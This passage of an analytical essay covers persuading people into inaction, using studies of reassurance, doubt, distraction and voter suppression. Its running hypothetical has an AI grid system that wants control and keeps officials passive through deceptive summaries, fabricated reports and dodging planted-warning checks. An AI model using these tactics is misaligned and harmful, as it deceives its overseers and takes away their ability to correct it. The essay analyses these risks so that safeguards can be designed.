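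Other listeners respond too much, because they mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose the minister starts with a 30% belief that there is danger, then reads a weak report that is 1.5 times as likely to appear if there is danger as if there is not. The minister's belief should rise to about 39%. If the minister reads six copies of the report under different names and takes them for independent reports, the belief rises to about 83%, which is enough for even the costly act.

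Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove that this mistake can leave a listener with no protection. In their example, a sender wants people to believe roughly the opposite of the truth. It succeeds a third of the time with one signal and two thirds of the time with ten coordinated signals. As the number of signals grows, the chance of success approaches certainty. They call this a worst case, since the listener never suspects coordination and the sender has as many signals as it needs. Against such a listener, the limits on inducing either action or inaction disappear, so inaction loses any advantage it had. An AI that can write a thousand reports in different styles is unusually well placed to exploit this.

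The calculation over time assumed that the manipulator cannot hide events. *Beeps* (Ely, 2017) studies a persuader who alone sees events unfold and decides what to tell the other person. A system that runs a grid might similarly be the first to know about a fault. If it could hide half of the events that would rouse people, the monthly risk would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance that people stay calm for 24 months would rise from about 29% to 54%. If it could hide four in five, that chance would be about 79%.

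## Does false reassurance reduce the demand for action?

An AI system that cannot hide a fault can still tell people that somebody is dealing with it. In the grid story, the supplier might announce a voluntary inspection scheme a week after the engineer's memo arrives. The minister could believe the whole memo and still decide that suspending the handover was no longer necessary. Experiments on pollution, elections and protests suggest that messages like this often make people less willing to act, though some of the effects are small and some people respond by doing more.

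### Companies that restrain themselves

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can head off strict environmental laws by taking milder steps of their own. In experiments on voters, activists and government officials, fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher laws. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

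This study found that reassurance also worked on activists and officials, the people most likely to press for a pollution law. That makes it better evidence for the inaction view than experiments on students who had no plans to act.

In a 2019 article for Stanford Graduate School of Business, Malhotra explains that a company might do more than the law requires to show citizens, activists and politicians that it is trying to solve a problem itself, which can suggest that burdensome rules are unnecessary. One of his examples is the stock market's circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast and might make a government less likely to impose a tax.

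People who respond this way may be sensible. Suppose a law would cost the country £50 million and prevent £80 million of pollution damage. If the industry voluntarily prevents half of that damage, the law would prevent only the other £40 million and would no longer be worth its cost. The industry has avoided the law by preventing only half the damage, much as the 1963 test ban calmed people while leaving most of the nuclear danger in place. But the public may not have lost anything, because it gets half the benefit without paying for the law.

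A company's announcement can also increase the demand for action, by drawing attention to a problem that people had not noticed or by suggesting that it is serious enough to need a law. In other experiments, announced changes in corporate practice sometimes increased support for legislation, depending partly on people's politics. If the minister had never read the engineer's memo, the supplier's inspection scheme might have been the first sign that anything was wrong.

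### Good news about emissions

In 2014, global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, asked whether this news would encourage people to cut emissions further. Some commentators had argued that gloomy messages were wearing the public out and that hopeful ones might work better.

In the main experiment, according to the abstract reprinted by the blog Desdemona Despair, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help reduce emissions than those who read the pessimistic one. The researchers also looked for evidence that good news made people feel more able to make a difference, but found none.

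The abstract compares the optimistic message with the pessimistic one. They could differ in effect because good news made people complacent, because bad news alarmed them, or both. If most of the difference came from the bad news, cheerful messages would achieve little more than silence, and the system would do better to keep the memo from reaching the minister. The experiment also measured motivation, and the petition experiments showed that attitudes and actions can respond to different things.

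The effect of hope also seems to depend on what people are hopeful about. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that separated "constructive hope", such as the belief that humanity will rise to the occasion, from "false hope", such as the belief that nature will take care of the problem. People with constructive hope were more willing to do things like sign petitions and contact officials, while false hope appeared to go with less engagement. The survey can't show which came first, and people may become hopeful because they are already campaigning. But it suggests that some kinds of reassurance could backfire on a manipulator who wants inaction. Telling a minister that the supplier will sort out a problem gives the minister a reason to wait, whereas saying "we can sort this out" might prompt the minister to act.

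### Confident forecasts

Reassurance can also mean telling people their side will win. Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, but she lost. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested whether such forecasts keep people from voting.

They start from a standard formula in political science. Let *P* be the chance that your vote decides the election, *B* the benefit to you if your side wins, *D* the satisfaction of doing your duty and *C* the cost of voting. You should vote if:

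***P* × *B* + *D* > *C***

A confident election forecast lowers *P* because it suggests to people that their votes won't change the result, even if they still think the election is important. Telling people that a danger is small lowers *B* instead, because they see less to gain from preventing it. The system could therefore keep an official passive by suggesting that action would make no difference, without changing how serious the official thinks the danger is.

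In the first study, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. Some read the candidate's projected vote share, some read the candidate's chance of winning, and others read both. Both numbers were based on the same polls, so a projected vote share of 55%, for example, corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who read "55%" expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, but people who read "87%" expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. This was partly because some people confused the two numbers. Of those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost the same number as their estimate of the vote share.

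About 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever version they saw. Saying so is free, so the second study charged people to vote. In a game with five rounds, 1,171 people joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it did not. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast that the researchers had generated at random.

Fewer people paid to vote the further the forecast was from even odds. A forecast of 70% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points compared with one of 50% (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a forecast of 90% reduced it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The projected vote share had no detectable effect, but it only ranged from 40% to 60%, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

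Because the forecasts were random, this is the closest of these experiments to a test of false reassurance, but it is not a pure one. Westwood and colleagues found no sign that it mattered which team was ahead, so players on the team that seemed sure to lose also stopped voting. Those players had not been reassured and may have given up, which is closer to fatalism.

The players were not calculating their influence carefully either. Winning rather than losing was worth $4, so a player who cared only about money should have paid the $1 only if their vote had more than a one in four chance of deciding the result. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how many others people were told were playing, from about 30 to 500. A larger group makes any one vote less likely to matter, but it did not change how people responded to the forecasts. People seem to have roughly considered whether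 the result was still open. If so, a manipulator would only need to make the outcome sound settled, without explaining why one person's effort is useless.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. Americans who expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit" have also been about 2.5% less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. In field experiments, telling people by telephone that a race was close increased turnout among those who answered, but postcards with the same message had no effect. This may be because nobody could check whether people had read the postcards.

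Officials can be overconfident too. According to press reports cited by Westwood and colleagues, the Obama administration responded mildly to Russian interference in the 2016 election partly because it expected Clinton to win. James Comey, then the director of the FBI, also expected her to win, but he told Congress that he was reopening an investigation into her emails. He later said he had felt it was his duty because he was certain she would win. Confidence in the result made a stronger response to Russia seem unnecessary, but it also made telling Congress seem safe. If the system convinces a minister that the grid is in no danger, the minister might likewise fail to act on the memo, or might sign an order to speed up the handover.

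### Leaving it to others

People who care about a problem may also stay at home because they expect others to turn up. Economists call this *free-riding*. If a protest succeeds, everyone who wanted it to succeed benefits, including those who stayed at home. People are more tempted to stay at home when they expect a larger turnout.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested this in Hong Kong, where democracy supporters marched every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and what percentage of the other students in the study they thought planned to. The day before the march, they told a random two thirds of the students the true figure, 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone. In total, 1,234 students completed all three parts.

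The true figure was higher than some students had guessed and lower than others had, so it pushed their expectations in opposite directions.

| Student's original guess | Students | Effect on the turnout they expected among the others | Effect on their own turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 873 | Up 4.5 points | Fell |
| Above 17% | 361 | Down 9.5 points | Rose |

Both effects on students' own turnout were statistically significant, but only about 3% of the students (fewer than 40 people) marched. The direction of the effects is therefore more informative than their size. Turnout was also self-reported, though the researchers found that students were willing to answer other sensitive questions honestly, such as whether they supported independence for Hong Kong.

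Cantoni and colleagues consider two other explanations besides free-riding. Students thought a bigger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, so news of a large turnout may have frightened some of them. Marching with a small group also shows more commitment than marching with a large one, which may appeal to people who want their friends to see how committed they are. The evidence for all three explanations is only suggestive.

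This result is the reverse of the earlier example, in which engineers speak up once enough colleagues have. Cantoni and colleagues think both patterns occur. They expect people to hold back in movements that last for years under governments that still allow some protest, and to join when a single confrontation will either bring down a dictator or crush the opposition.

Even within one country, the two sides of a dispute can respond differently to turnout estimates. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments in Germany, run before protests that would meet counter-protests. The experiments showed 1,464 supporters of the right-leaning and left-leaning movements either low or high official estimates of turnout. When they expected a larger protest on their own side, left-leaning supporters became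 more willing to go and right-leaning supporters became less willing. The expected size of the other side's protest made no difference. Hager and colleagues suggest that the left-leaning supporters had stronger social motives, such as wanting to take part with others. The experiments measured what people intended to do, and some may not have followed through.

A manipulator who tells people that plenty of others are going to a protest could therefore increase turnout by mistake. The message's effect also depends on how many people it takes to stop something. Suppose the system privately tells each of the ten safety engineers, any one of whom can halt the handover, that a colleague has already filed an objection. If this reduces each engineer's chance of objecting from 30% to 3%, the chance of a halt falls from about 97% to about 26%, even though all ten may still think the handover is dangerous.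 But if eight of ten directors must agree to stop something, a director who hears that seven others have already agreed has a strong reason to join them, because theirs would be the deciding vote.

Free-riding is therefore most dangerous under the rule that otherwise gives the best protection. The ministry could easily reduce the problem by publishing every objection as it arrives, so that an engineer could see that the colleague had not objected.

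Keeping someone at home once may also have lasting effects. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2019), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues used incentives to get some Hong Kong students to attend a protest. Those students were more likely to attend another one a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. If staying home can also become a habit, a person who leaves one protest to others may be harder to recruit for the next.

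### Pledges and campaigns in the AI industry

Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on AI, in which some participants read about a company's safety pledge, or an argument that the risks are exaggerated, and then say how much regulation they want. Conversations with AI change people's opinions on many other policies, so they can probably change opinions on AI regulation too. But we can only guess by how much, and whether people would then act differently.

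The environmental results may not carry over well to AI. Outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, but they often can't check whether a company tests its AI models as carefully as it says. An empty pledge could therefore keep reassuring people for longer in AI. But people who know they can't check a pledge may give it less weight. The finding that reassurance works best when a whole industry takes part suggests that joint promises, such as the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, would reduce support for regulation more than a single company's promise.

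AI companies and their investors also spend money on politics directly. Leading the Future, a network of American political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It says it opposes policies that would stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States in AI, and that it wants one set of national rules instead of different laws in each state. That November, an affiliated group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for national rules.

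None of these stated aims is to calm the public. An advertisement about the jobs that AI will create counts as reassurance here only if it also claims that the dangers are small or under control. Its sponsors may also sincerely think that the dangers are exaggerated, in which case saying so is not lying. The campaign is good evidence that people with money at stake want to limit regulation, but much more evidence would be needed to show that they have made voters less worried, or that they used deception to do it.

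### When the reassurance is true

Honest reassurance would also reduce the demand for action, so a drop in demand is not by itself a sign of manipulation. If the odd log entries come from a display fault that the supplier has fixed, the minister should worry less, and a system that tells the minister so is being helpful.

Reassurance is manipulative when it works by deceiving people. The system might say that the supplier has fixed the fault when it knows that nobody has looked at it. It might announce an inspection scheme that it expects to fail. Or it might say something true in order to give a false impression. For example, it could report that carbon emissions stopped growing in 2014 without adding that the world still emitted about as much that year as the year before. Someone who heard only that growth had stopped might think the problem was nearly solved.

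In the Hong Kong experiment, this happened by accident. The researchers truthfully told students that 17% of participants planned to march. Students who had underestimated this figure then raised their estimates of how many would actually go from about 6% to about 13%. Only 3% went, so the accurate statement made their expectations less accurate. The researchers could not have known turnout would be so low, and they suggest it was low because a well-known bookseller who was due to lead the march withdrew that morning, fearing for his safety. But if someone had known that most of the students who planned to march would not go, and had used the same figure to keep others at home, most people would call the statement deceptive even though it was true.

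An experiment on support for regulation cannot separate these cases, because the survey answers would be the same in both. In the earlier example of the pollution law, suppose people stop asking for the law because they believe the industry's voluntary scheme will prevent £40 million of damage. If it does, they have made a reasonable choice. If it prevents only £10 million, the law would still prevent £70 million of damage for £50 million, and they have been persuaded to give up a law worth having.

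A better experiment would give half of the participants only the company's announcement, and the other half the announcement plus an independent estimate of what the scheme achieves. If the second group wanted much more regulation, the announcement alone probably misled people. Finding out whether the company meant to mislead them would require evidence of what its managers knew when they wrote it. The experiment also needs someone outside the company who can make the estimate. An inspector with a meter could do this for a factory, but an AI company may be the only one that has run the tests on its model.

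## Do doubt, distraction and fatalism keep people from acting?

An AI company that has run all the tests on its own model can say that the evidence against the model is inconclusive instead of claiming that the model is safe. In the grid story, the supplier might tell the minister that the engineer's memo raises good questions and that experts disagree about the answers. The minister would stay worried, but might wait for the experts to agree before acting.

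Governments and companies have deliberately used doubt, distraction and fatalism, sometimes on a huge scale. It is much less clear how well these methods worked, because there is plenty of evidence about what the manipulators sent out but little about what their audiences did as a result.

### Doubt about whether there is a danger

The tobacco industry is the best-known case. In a 1969 memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, someone at Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette company, proposed using cigarette advertisements to answer the industry's critics. The writer stated that "Doubt is our product" and thought it was the best way to compete with the facts the public already knew about smoking and disease, and a way to establish a controversy.

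Three years later Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations at the Tobacco Institute, told its president that the industry had relied on a single strategy for nearly twenty years. In his memo, which SourceWatch also quotes, he described a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", defending people's right to smoke, and encouraging more research.

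Doubt suited the industry because its customers already smoked. A smoker who was unsure whether cigarettes were dangerous would probably keep smoking, and an unsure legislator would probably leave the law unchanged. Neither had to believe cigarettes were safe. The call for research also gave people a respectable reason to wait, much like the minister's six-month study.

These memos are strong evidence of what the industry intended, but not of how many people kept smoking because of its campaign. Nicotine is addictive, so many smokers would have kept smoking anyway, and smoking in the United States did eventually decline. The campaign may have delayed that decline by years. To measure the delay, researchers would have to compare similar smokers who did and did not hear the industry's arguments, which is difficult because nearly everyone heard them.

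### Doubt about where the danger begins

Another kind of doubt can stop a group from acting even when every member is sure that the danger is real. The evidence comes from laboratory games that imitate climate negotiations. Each player can pay to cut emissions, and if the group cuts too little, it crosses a threshold and everyone suffers a large loss.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups usually cooperated and avoided the loss when they knew the threshold for avoiding it. When players knew only that the threshold lay within a range, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect.

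An invented example shows why the location matters so much. Suppose ten countries are each handing over 20 power stations to the same AI system. The system will be able to seize all ten grids unless the countries together keep enough stations under human control. Keeping one under human control costs a country £1 million, and a seizure would cost each country £50 million.

If the countries know that they need exactly 100 stations, each can agree to keep ten. A country that kept only nine would save £1 million and lose £50 million, so no country has a reason to cheat. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement".

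Now suppose the number of stations needed to prevent a seizure is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 200. Keeping one more station costs a country £1 million and reduces the risk of a seizure by half a percentage point, which is worth £250,000 to that country. Each country therefore does best to keep none, and the system seizes all the grids. Together, they could have kept every station for £200 million and avoided losses of £500 million.

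| Stations needed to prevent a seizure | What one more station is worth to the country that keeps it | Stations the countries can agree to keep without a way to punish cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | £50 million, if it is the hundredth | 100 |
| Between 91 and 110 | £2.5 million | 110 |
| Between 51 and 150 | £0.5 million | 0 |
| Between 1 and 200 | £0.25 million | 0 |

In the last two rows, all ten governments know that they will lose their grids if they do nothing, yet none of them acts. Being unsure about the size of the loss has much less effect. If a seizure might cost each country between £20 million and £80 million, with an average of £50 million, paying £10 million to prevent it is still a good deal.

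The table also has a sharp dividing line at 50 possible numbers. Cooperation holds only when the range is smaller than that, because one more station is then worth more than the £1 million it costs. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a prediction of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around the dividing line. A manipulator who makes a group slightly less certain might therefore achieve nothing, unless that small change crosses the line, in which case it might achieve a great deal.

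Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that all groups succeeded when they knew the exact threshold. Uncertainty was especially harmful when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. The grid system might exploit this by getting ten credible experts, who all accept that the danger is real, to publish incompatible estimates of how many stations are enough. But the experimenters told players truthfully what was uncertain, so the experiment did not test whether a manipulator could create the same uncertainty.

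*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players still cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none. A manipulator who wants inaction would therefore do better to persuade people that harm grows gradually, with no point of no return, than to make them unsure where that point lies.

This mechanism works only on a group whose members each pay for their own efforts and share the benefits, so it would not stop a single minister who could speak for all ten countries from acting. In the example, when the range is wide, each extra station is worth between £2.5 million and £5 million to the ten countries together, so the minister would keep as many as might be needed. If the countries can't agree on where the danger begins, they could get a similar result by signing a treaty that fines any country that doesn't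 keep its share of the stations.

### Distraction

People had long suspected the Chinese government of hiring as many as two million people to post on social media while pretending to be ordinary citizens. These posters are known as the "50c party" because each supposedly earned fifty Chinese cents per post. Many academics, and most journalists and activists, thought they argued the government's side in political debates.

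King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, had a rare source of evidence in leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. In many of the emails, government workers reported posts they had made, and the researchers extracted more than 43,000 of these posts.

The researchers then looked for accounts elsewhere that behaved in the same way. To test their guesses, they privately asked the owners of these accounts whether they did this kind of work. A similar share said yes as among the account owners exposed by the leak. The researchers estimated that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year. This figure is less precise than it looks, because it depends on other districts working much as Zhanggong did.

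Very few of the posts argued with anyone. According to Privacy International's summary of the findings, the posts avoided controversial issues and instead changed the subject or cheered for China, the regime's symbols and the Communist Party's revolutionary history. They came in bursts, often when officials had reason to fear unrest.

Changing the subject has an advantage over arguing because it gives critics nothing to answer. If a government worker replies to a complaint about a corrupt mayor, the person who complained will probably respond, and more people will read about the mayor. Posting a hundred cheerful messages about a national holiday avoids this. King and colleagues also reported in 2013 that Chinese censors allowed criticism of the government but suppressed posts that might lead people to act together, which suggests that the authorities worry less about what people think than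 about whether they will gather in the street.

The study measured what government workers posted and when, but not what readers did afterwards, so it's an inference that the posts prevented protests. Comparing days with many posts to days with few could not confirm it. If the government posts most when unrest is most likely, days with many posts may have more protests even if the posts prevent some. The government may also be mistaken about what works, just as companies sometimes spend a lot on advertising that doesn't sell anything. An official who has to report a monthly number of posts has little reason to ask whether they do any good.

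An AI could certainly write that much. If each post took 100 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) and a million tokens cost $1, a year of posts would cost about $45,000. It would be harder to get millions of accounts that look real, and to get people to read the posts.

In the grid story, distraction would probably work better on the minister than on the engineer. The minister has dozens of other problems, any of which could fill the week, while the engineer's job is to read the logs.

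### Telling people not to vote

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Kremlin-backed Internet Research Agency ran social media accounts that posed as American. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019) describes the aim as sowing discord and influencing the result. According to the news report *Russian trolls' chief target was 'black US voters' in 2016*, the committee concluded that the agency had targeted African-Americans more than any other group and had tried to deter them from voting.

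One of its Facebook advertisements, which claimed to come from an African American group, called for a boycott of the election, saying "No one represents Black people. Don't go to vote." This message is fatalistic because readers could care a great deal about how the government treated them and still accept it if they believed that neither candidate would help. Other messages relied on ordinary deception. An analysis for the Senate, which Courthouse News quotes, found that the campaign urged Black communities to "follow the wrong voting procedures".

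The agency may have gathered an audience before it tried to discourage anyone from voting. Kim (2018) found it ran about twice as many seemingly non-political advertisements as political ones between February and July 2016. Messages meant to keep people from voting came later, close to the election. Kim suggests the seemingly non-political ones may have helped the agency find and recruit the right people.

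For years, nobody knew whether such messages had kept anyone from voting. The best evidence so far comes from *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026). About 13,500 Americans had agreed to install software that recorded the advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers identified nearly 60,000 of these ads as attempts at voter suppression, and used official records to check which participants had voted.

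Turnout was 65.9% among people who had seen such an advertisement and 67.8% among people who had not, after the researchers weighted the second group to resemble the first on 35 characteristics. The gap of 1.86 percentage points was statistically significant. It was far larger among the voters whom the advertisers had targeted most heavily. It reached 17.3 points among non-white voters in battleground states who lived in counties with a non-white majority.

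The study was not an experiment, so the gap could have other causes. Advertisers may have targeted people who were unlikely to vote for reasons that the 35 characteristics missed. Kim and colleagues checked for this using turnout in 2012, which the advertisements could not have affected, and found little sign of it.

More seriously, the result depends on the comparison group. Turnout among people who had seen these advertisements was not significantly different from turnout among people who had seen no political advertisements. It was lower than among people who had seen only other political advertisements, but not significantly so. Those other advertisements were associated with higher turnout, so part of the gap may be because some people in the comparison group had seen messages that encouraged them to vote.

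Kim and colleagues counted four kinds of message as suppression: calls for a boycott, deception, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on the candidate the reader was likely to support. Only some of these are fatalistic, and not all the sponsors were Russian, so the 1.86 points don't measure the effect of fatalism or of the Russian campaign.

The researchers estimate that the gap amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. They seem to have applied it to all roughly 250 million Americans of voting age, including those who never saw such an advertisement. The true number would then be smaller, even if the advertisements caused the entire gap.

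There is even more reason to be cautious about the 17.3 points. The researchers warn that the estimates for some subgroups are imprecise, and it would be remarkable if a few advertisements kept more than one in six people from voting. In *Big if true*, Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) challenge a large group of studies which claim that minor influences easily change how voters behave. Many of the influences they discuss have little to do with politics, whereas an advertisement that says "Don't go to vote" is directly about voting. Their scepticism is still a good reason to wait for someone to repeat this result in another election.

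### Gloomy messages about the climate

A randomised experiment assigns messages by chance, so nobody chooses which people see which message. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage of literature instead.

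The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But it reduced the effort they put into a tree-planting task. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations of digits, and the researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed. The work was dull, so it measured whether people would do something that took more effort than a click.

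Fatalism may explain this. People who have just read that the planet is in terrible trouble may want to tell others but feel that one more tree is pointless. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention this explanation but didn't measure whether people felt helpless, and two other results make it less convincing.

Some messages that were not especially gloomy also reduced tree planting. One asked people to write a letter to a member of a future generation about what they were doing for the climate, and another invited them to join in and work together. The approaches that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of patience by the time they reached the tree-planting task. When the researchers adjusted for completion time, five of the other approaches appeared to increase planting, although some of the negative effects remained.

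The experiment therefore shows that a message can increase an easy act and reduce a harder one, but not that fatalism is the reason. In a linked study, neither behavioural scientists nor members of the public accurately predicted the messages' effects on tree planting in the United States, which suggests that a manipulator would also have trouble choosing the right message.

The voting game described earlier may be better evidence that hopelessness discourages action, although people may be more reluctant to give up on something they care about more than a few dollars.

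### Evidence that people act anyway

Some political scientists argued in the 1990s that negative campaigning, in which candidates attack their opponents, puts people off voting. In *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) combined the existing studies and found no reliable evidence that it lowers turnout, but they found that it slightly lowers people's trust in government and their sense that they can influence politics.

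Negative campaigns seem to make people feel a little more powerless, as a fatalistic message is meant to, but there is no reliable evidence that they reduce turnout. People may vote out of habit or duty even when they think it won't achieve much. The grid engineer might likewise file an objection because the job requires it, even while expecting the minister to ignore it.

An average of zero can also hide opposite effects on different groups. Lau and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, write that negative campaigns may bring committed partisans out to vote while putting off independents. Only nine studies addressed this, and the difference was not statistically significant. Candidates who attack an opponent also usually want to win votes, whereas the Russian advertisements told people outright to stay at home. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that unpleasant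 politics does not demobilise people in general, but weaker evidence about messages designed to demobilise a chosen group.

A much larger experiment measured the effect on chosen groups directly. During the 2020 US election, a campaign showed two million voters in five battleground states advertisements for Joe Biden and against Donald Trump. According to the summary of the original results in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, the advertisements had no effect on turnout on average, but they made Biden's supporters 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote and Trump's supporters 0.3 points less likely. The 0.3-point drop only just reached statistical significance and is about a sixth of the gap that Kim and colleagues found, even though the advertisements ran for eight months.

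If deliberate demobilisation works at all through advertisements, the effect on an average person is therefore probably small. But a small effect can change the result of a close election. Suppose that in one state the first candidate has a million supporters, 660,000 of whom plan to vote, while 655,000 people plan to vote for the second. If a third of the first candidate's supporters see messages that lower their turnout by 1.86 percentage points, that candidate gets about 6,200 fewer votes and loses.

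The same effect would hardly help the grid system with a small group of officials. Eight of the ten regional directors must agree to stop the handover. If each director's chance of voting to stop it fell from 90% to 88%, the chance of getting at least eight votes would fall only from about 93% to 89%. Any one of the ten engineers can halt the handover, so lowering each engineer's chance of doing so from 30% to 28% would barely change the chance that at least one does.

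However, people wrote the tobacco memos, the Chinese posts and the 2016 advertisements, and their audiences saw the same words as thousands of others. An AI could talk to each director separately and answer their particular reasons for wanting to stop. In the petition experiments, such conversations increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points. If they could discourage people about as well, and lowered each director's chance of acting from 90% to 75%, the group's chance of stopping the handover would fall from 93% to about 53%. That estimate of the AI's effect may be far too high, since directors who have decided to stop a dangerous project are probably harder to persuade than people who hadn't yet signed a petition they liked.

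## What a trusted AI adviser adds

Most people in the experiments described so far spent a few minutes with a chatbot they had no history with. The minister in the grid story has used the system every day for two years. It has nearly always been right, and the minister now sees most documents only as summaries it wrote.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI researcher Beth Barnes argues that our ancestors gained from manipulating each other and from resisting manipulation, so we should expect strangers to have few easy ways of talking us into important changes during a short conversation. That protection may not apply to an AI adviser someone has used for two years, because it is no longer a stranger.

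### Advice that nobody thinks to resist

When GPT-3 was still considered impressive, Barnes imagined an assistant that answers correctly on everyday matters its user can check. The user then starts to trust it on matters they can't check, gets the news from its summaries and finds it hard to switch to another product. She gave a 30% chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, but called her figures "very made-up".

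*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* illustrates this with a politician whose AI claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. This time, the AI's claim seems well supported. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank report includes graphs showing that the adviser's suggestions have turned out badly, and angry emails arrive from constituents. The AI has fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

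"Manipulating People into Inaction or into Action" argues that an AI persuader differs from a salesman, whose customers know what he wants and are on guard. A politician with a trusted AI adviser has good reason to believe it, sees mostly what it selects, and works with people who also get their information from it. A false claim from the AI looks like all the surprising claims that turned out to be true, so the politician never tries to resist it.

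This argument assumes that the AI outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely and is trying hard to deceive, that its copies cooperate, and that nobody has taken precautions. But a weaker system could still benefit from the first step, in which people come to trust it because its advice is good.

Good advice shows that a system is competent, but says much less about its goals. Suppose the minister initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the system secretly wants control of the grid. A system that wanted this would have every reason to give sound advice about flood defences and staff rotas in the meantime, just as an honest one would. If both would have produced the same thousand good briefings, the minister should still put the chance at 10%. In practice, the minister has probably stopped thinking about it. (A clumsy system might have given itself away by now, so a clean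 record does count for something.)

Daily use also makes up for the fading effect of any single conversation. Barnes points out that a persuader only has to get people to trust it above other sources and come back before the effect wears off, and the minister comes back every morning.

### A warning that gets lost in the summary

Suppose the engineer writes in the memo that the system sent eleven unapproved switching commands on Tuesday, and asks the minister to suspend the handover until someone can explain them. In its summary, the system writes that engineering has noticed some unexplained log entries and recommends further investigation. Everything in the summary is true, but it leaves out the unapproved commands and the request to suspend.

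The minister who reads this summary doesn't know there is anything to decide, and so has no view about the danger, whether complacent or fatalistic. The system therefore doesn't have to talk the minister out of acting. It also doesn't need to know the minister's action threshold, which caused the manipulator so much trouble in the worked model.

The minister's colleagues might still mention the memo. If five of them read the original and each has a 30% chance of raising it, the chance that at least one does is about 83%. If all five read the same summary, they have nothing to raise, and when the minister asks whether engineering is worried about anything, they will honestly say it is nothing much.

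The engineer could also walk into the minister's office. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* accepts that such a visit might sometimes work, but expects most people to treat it as one argument against the many they have already heard. A blackout reported on the radio is much harder to filter out. Filtering therefore works better against memos than against the public accidents that revive alarm, although the system could still influence how the minister interprets them.

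Spot checks would not help much. If the minister reads the original behind one summary in 50, the chance of catching a single altered one is 2%. A better safeguard would be a rule that any request from staff to suspend the handover goes to the minister unsummarised. The ministry could also plant some invented warnings and see what reaches the minister. If the system weakened half of all such warnings, the chance that ten planted ones would all arrive intact would be about one in a thousand. This test works only if the system can't tell which warnings are real.

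### Calm that nobody intended

A system with no hidden goal could produce the same bad summary. Perhaps its developer trained it on ratings from busy ministers, who gave higher marks to short summaries without bad news. Barnes warned that training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if nobody is trying to build a persuasive system.

Even an AI that behaves perfectly could have a similar effect, because people see little need to check the work of something polite, useful and honest. Some people draw the odd conclusion that humanity might be safer with an AI that occasionally betrayed its users, because they would stay careful about how much power they gave it, though no company is likely to sell such an AI.

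*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers used AI models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such conversations.

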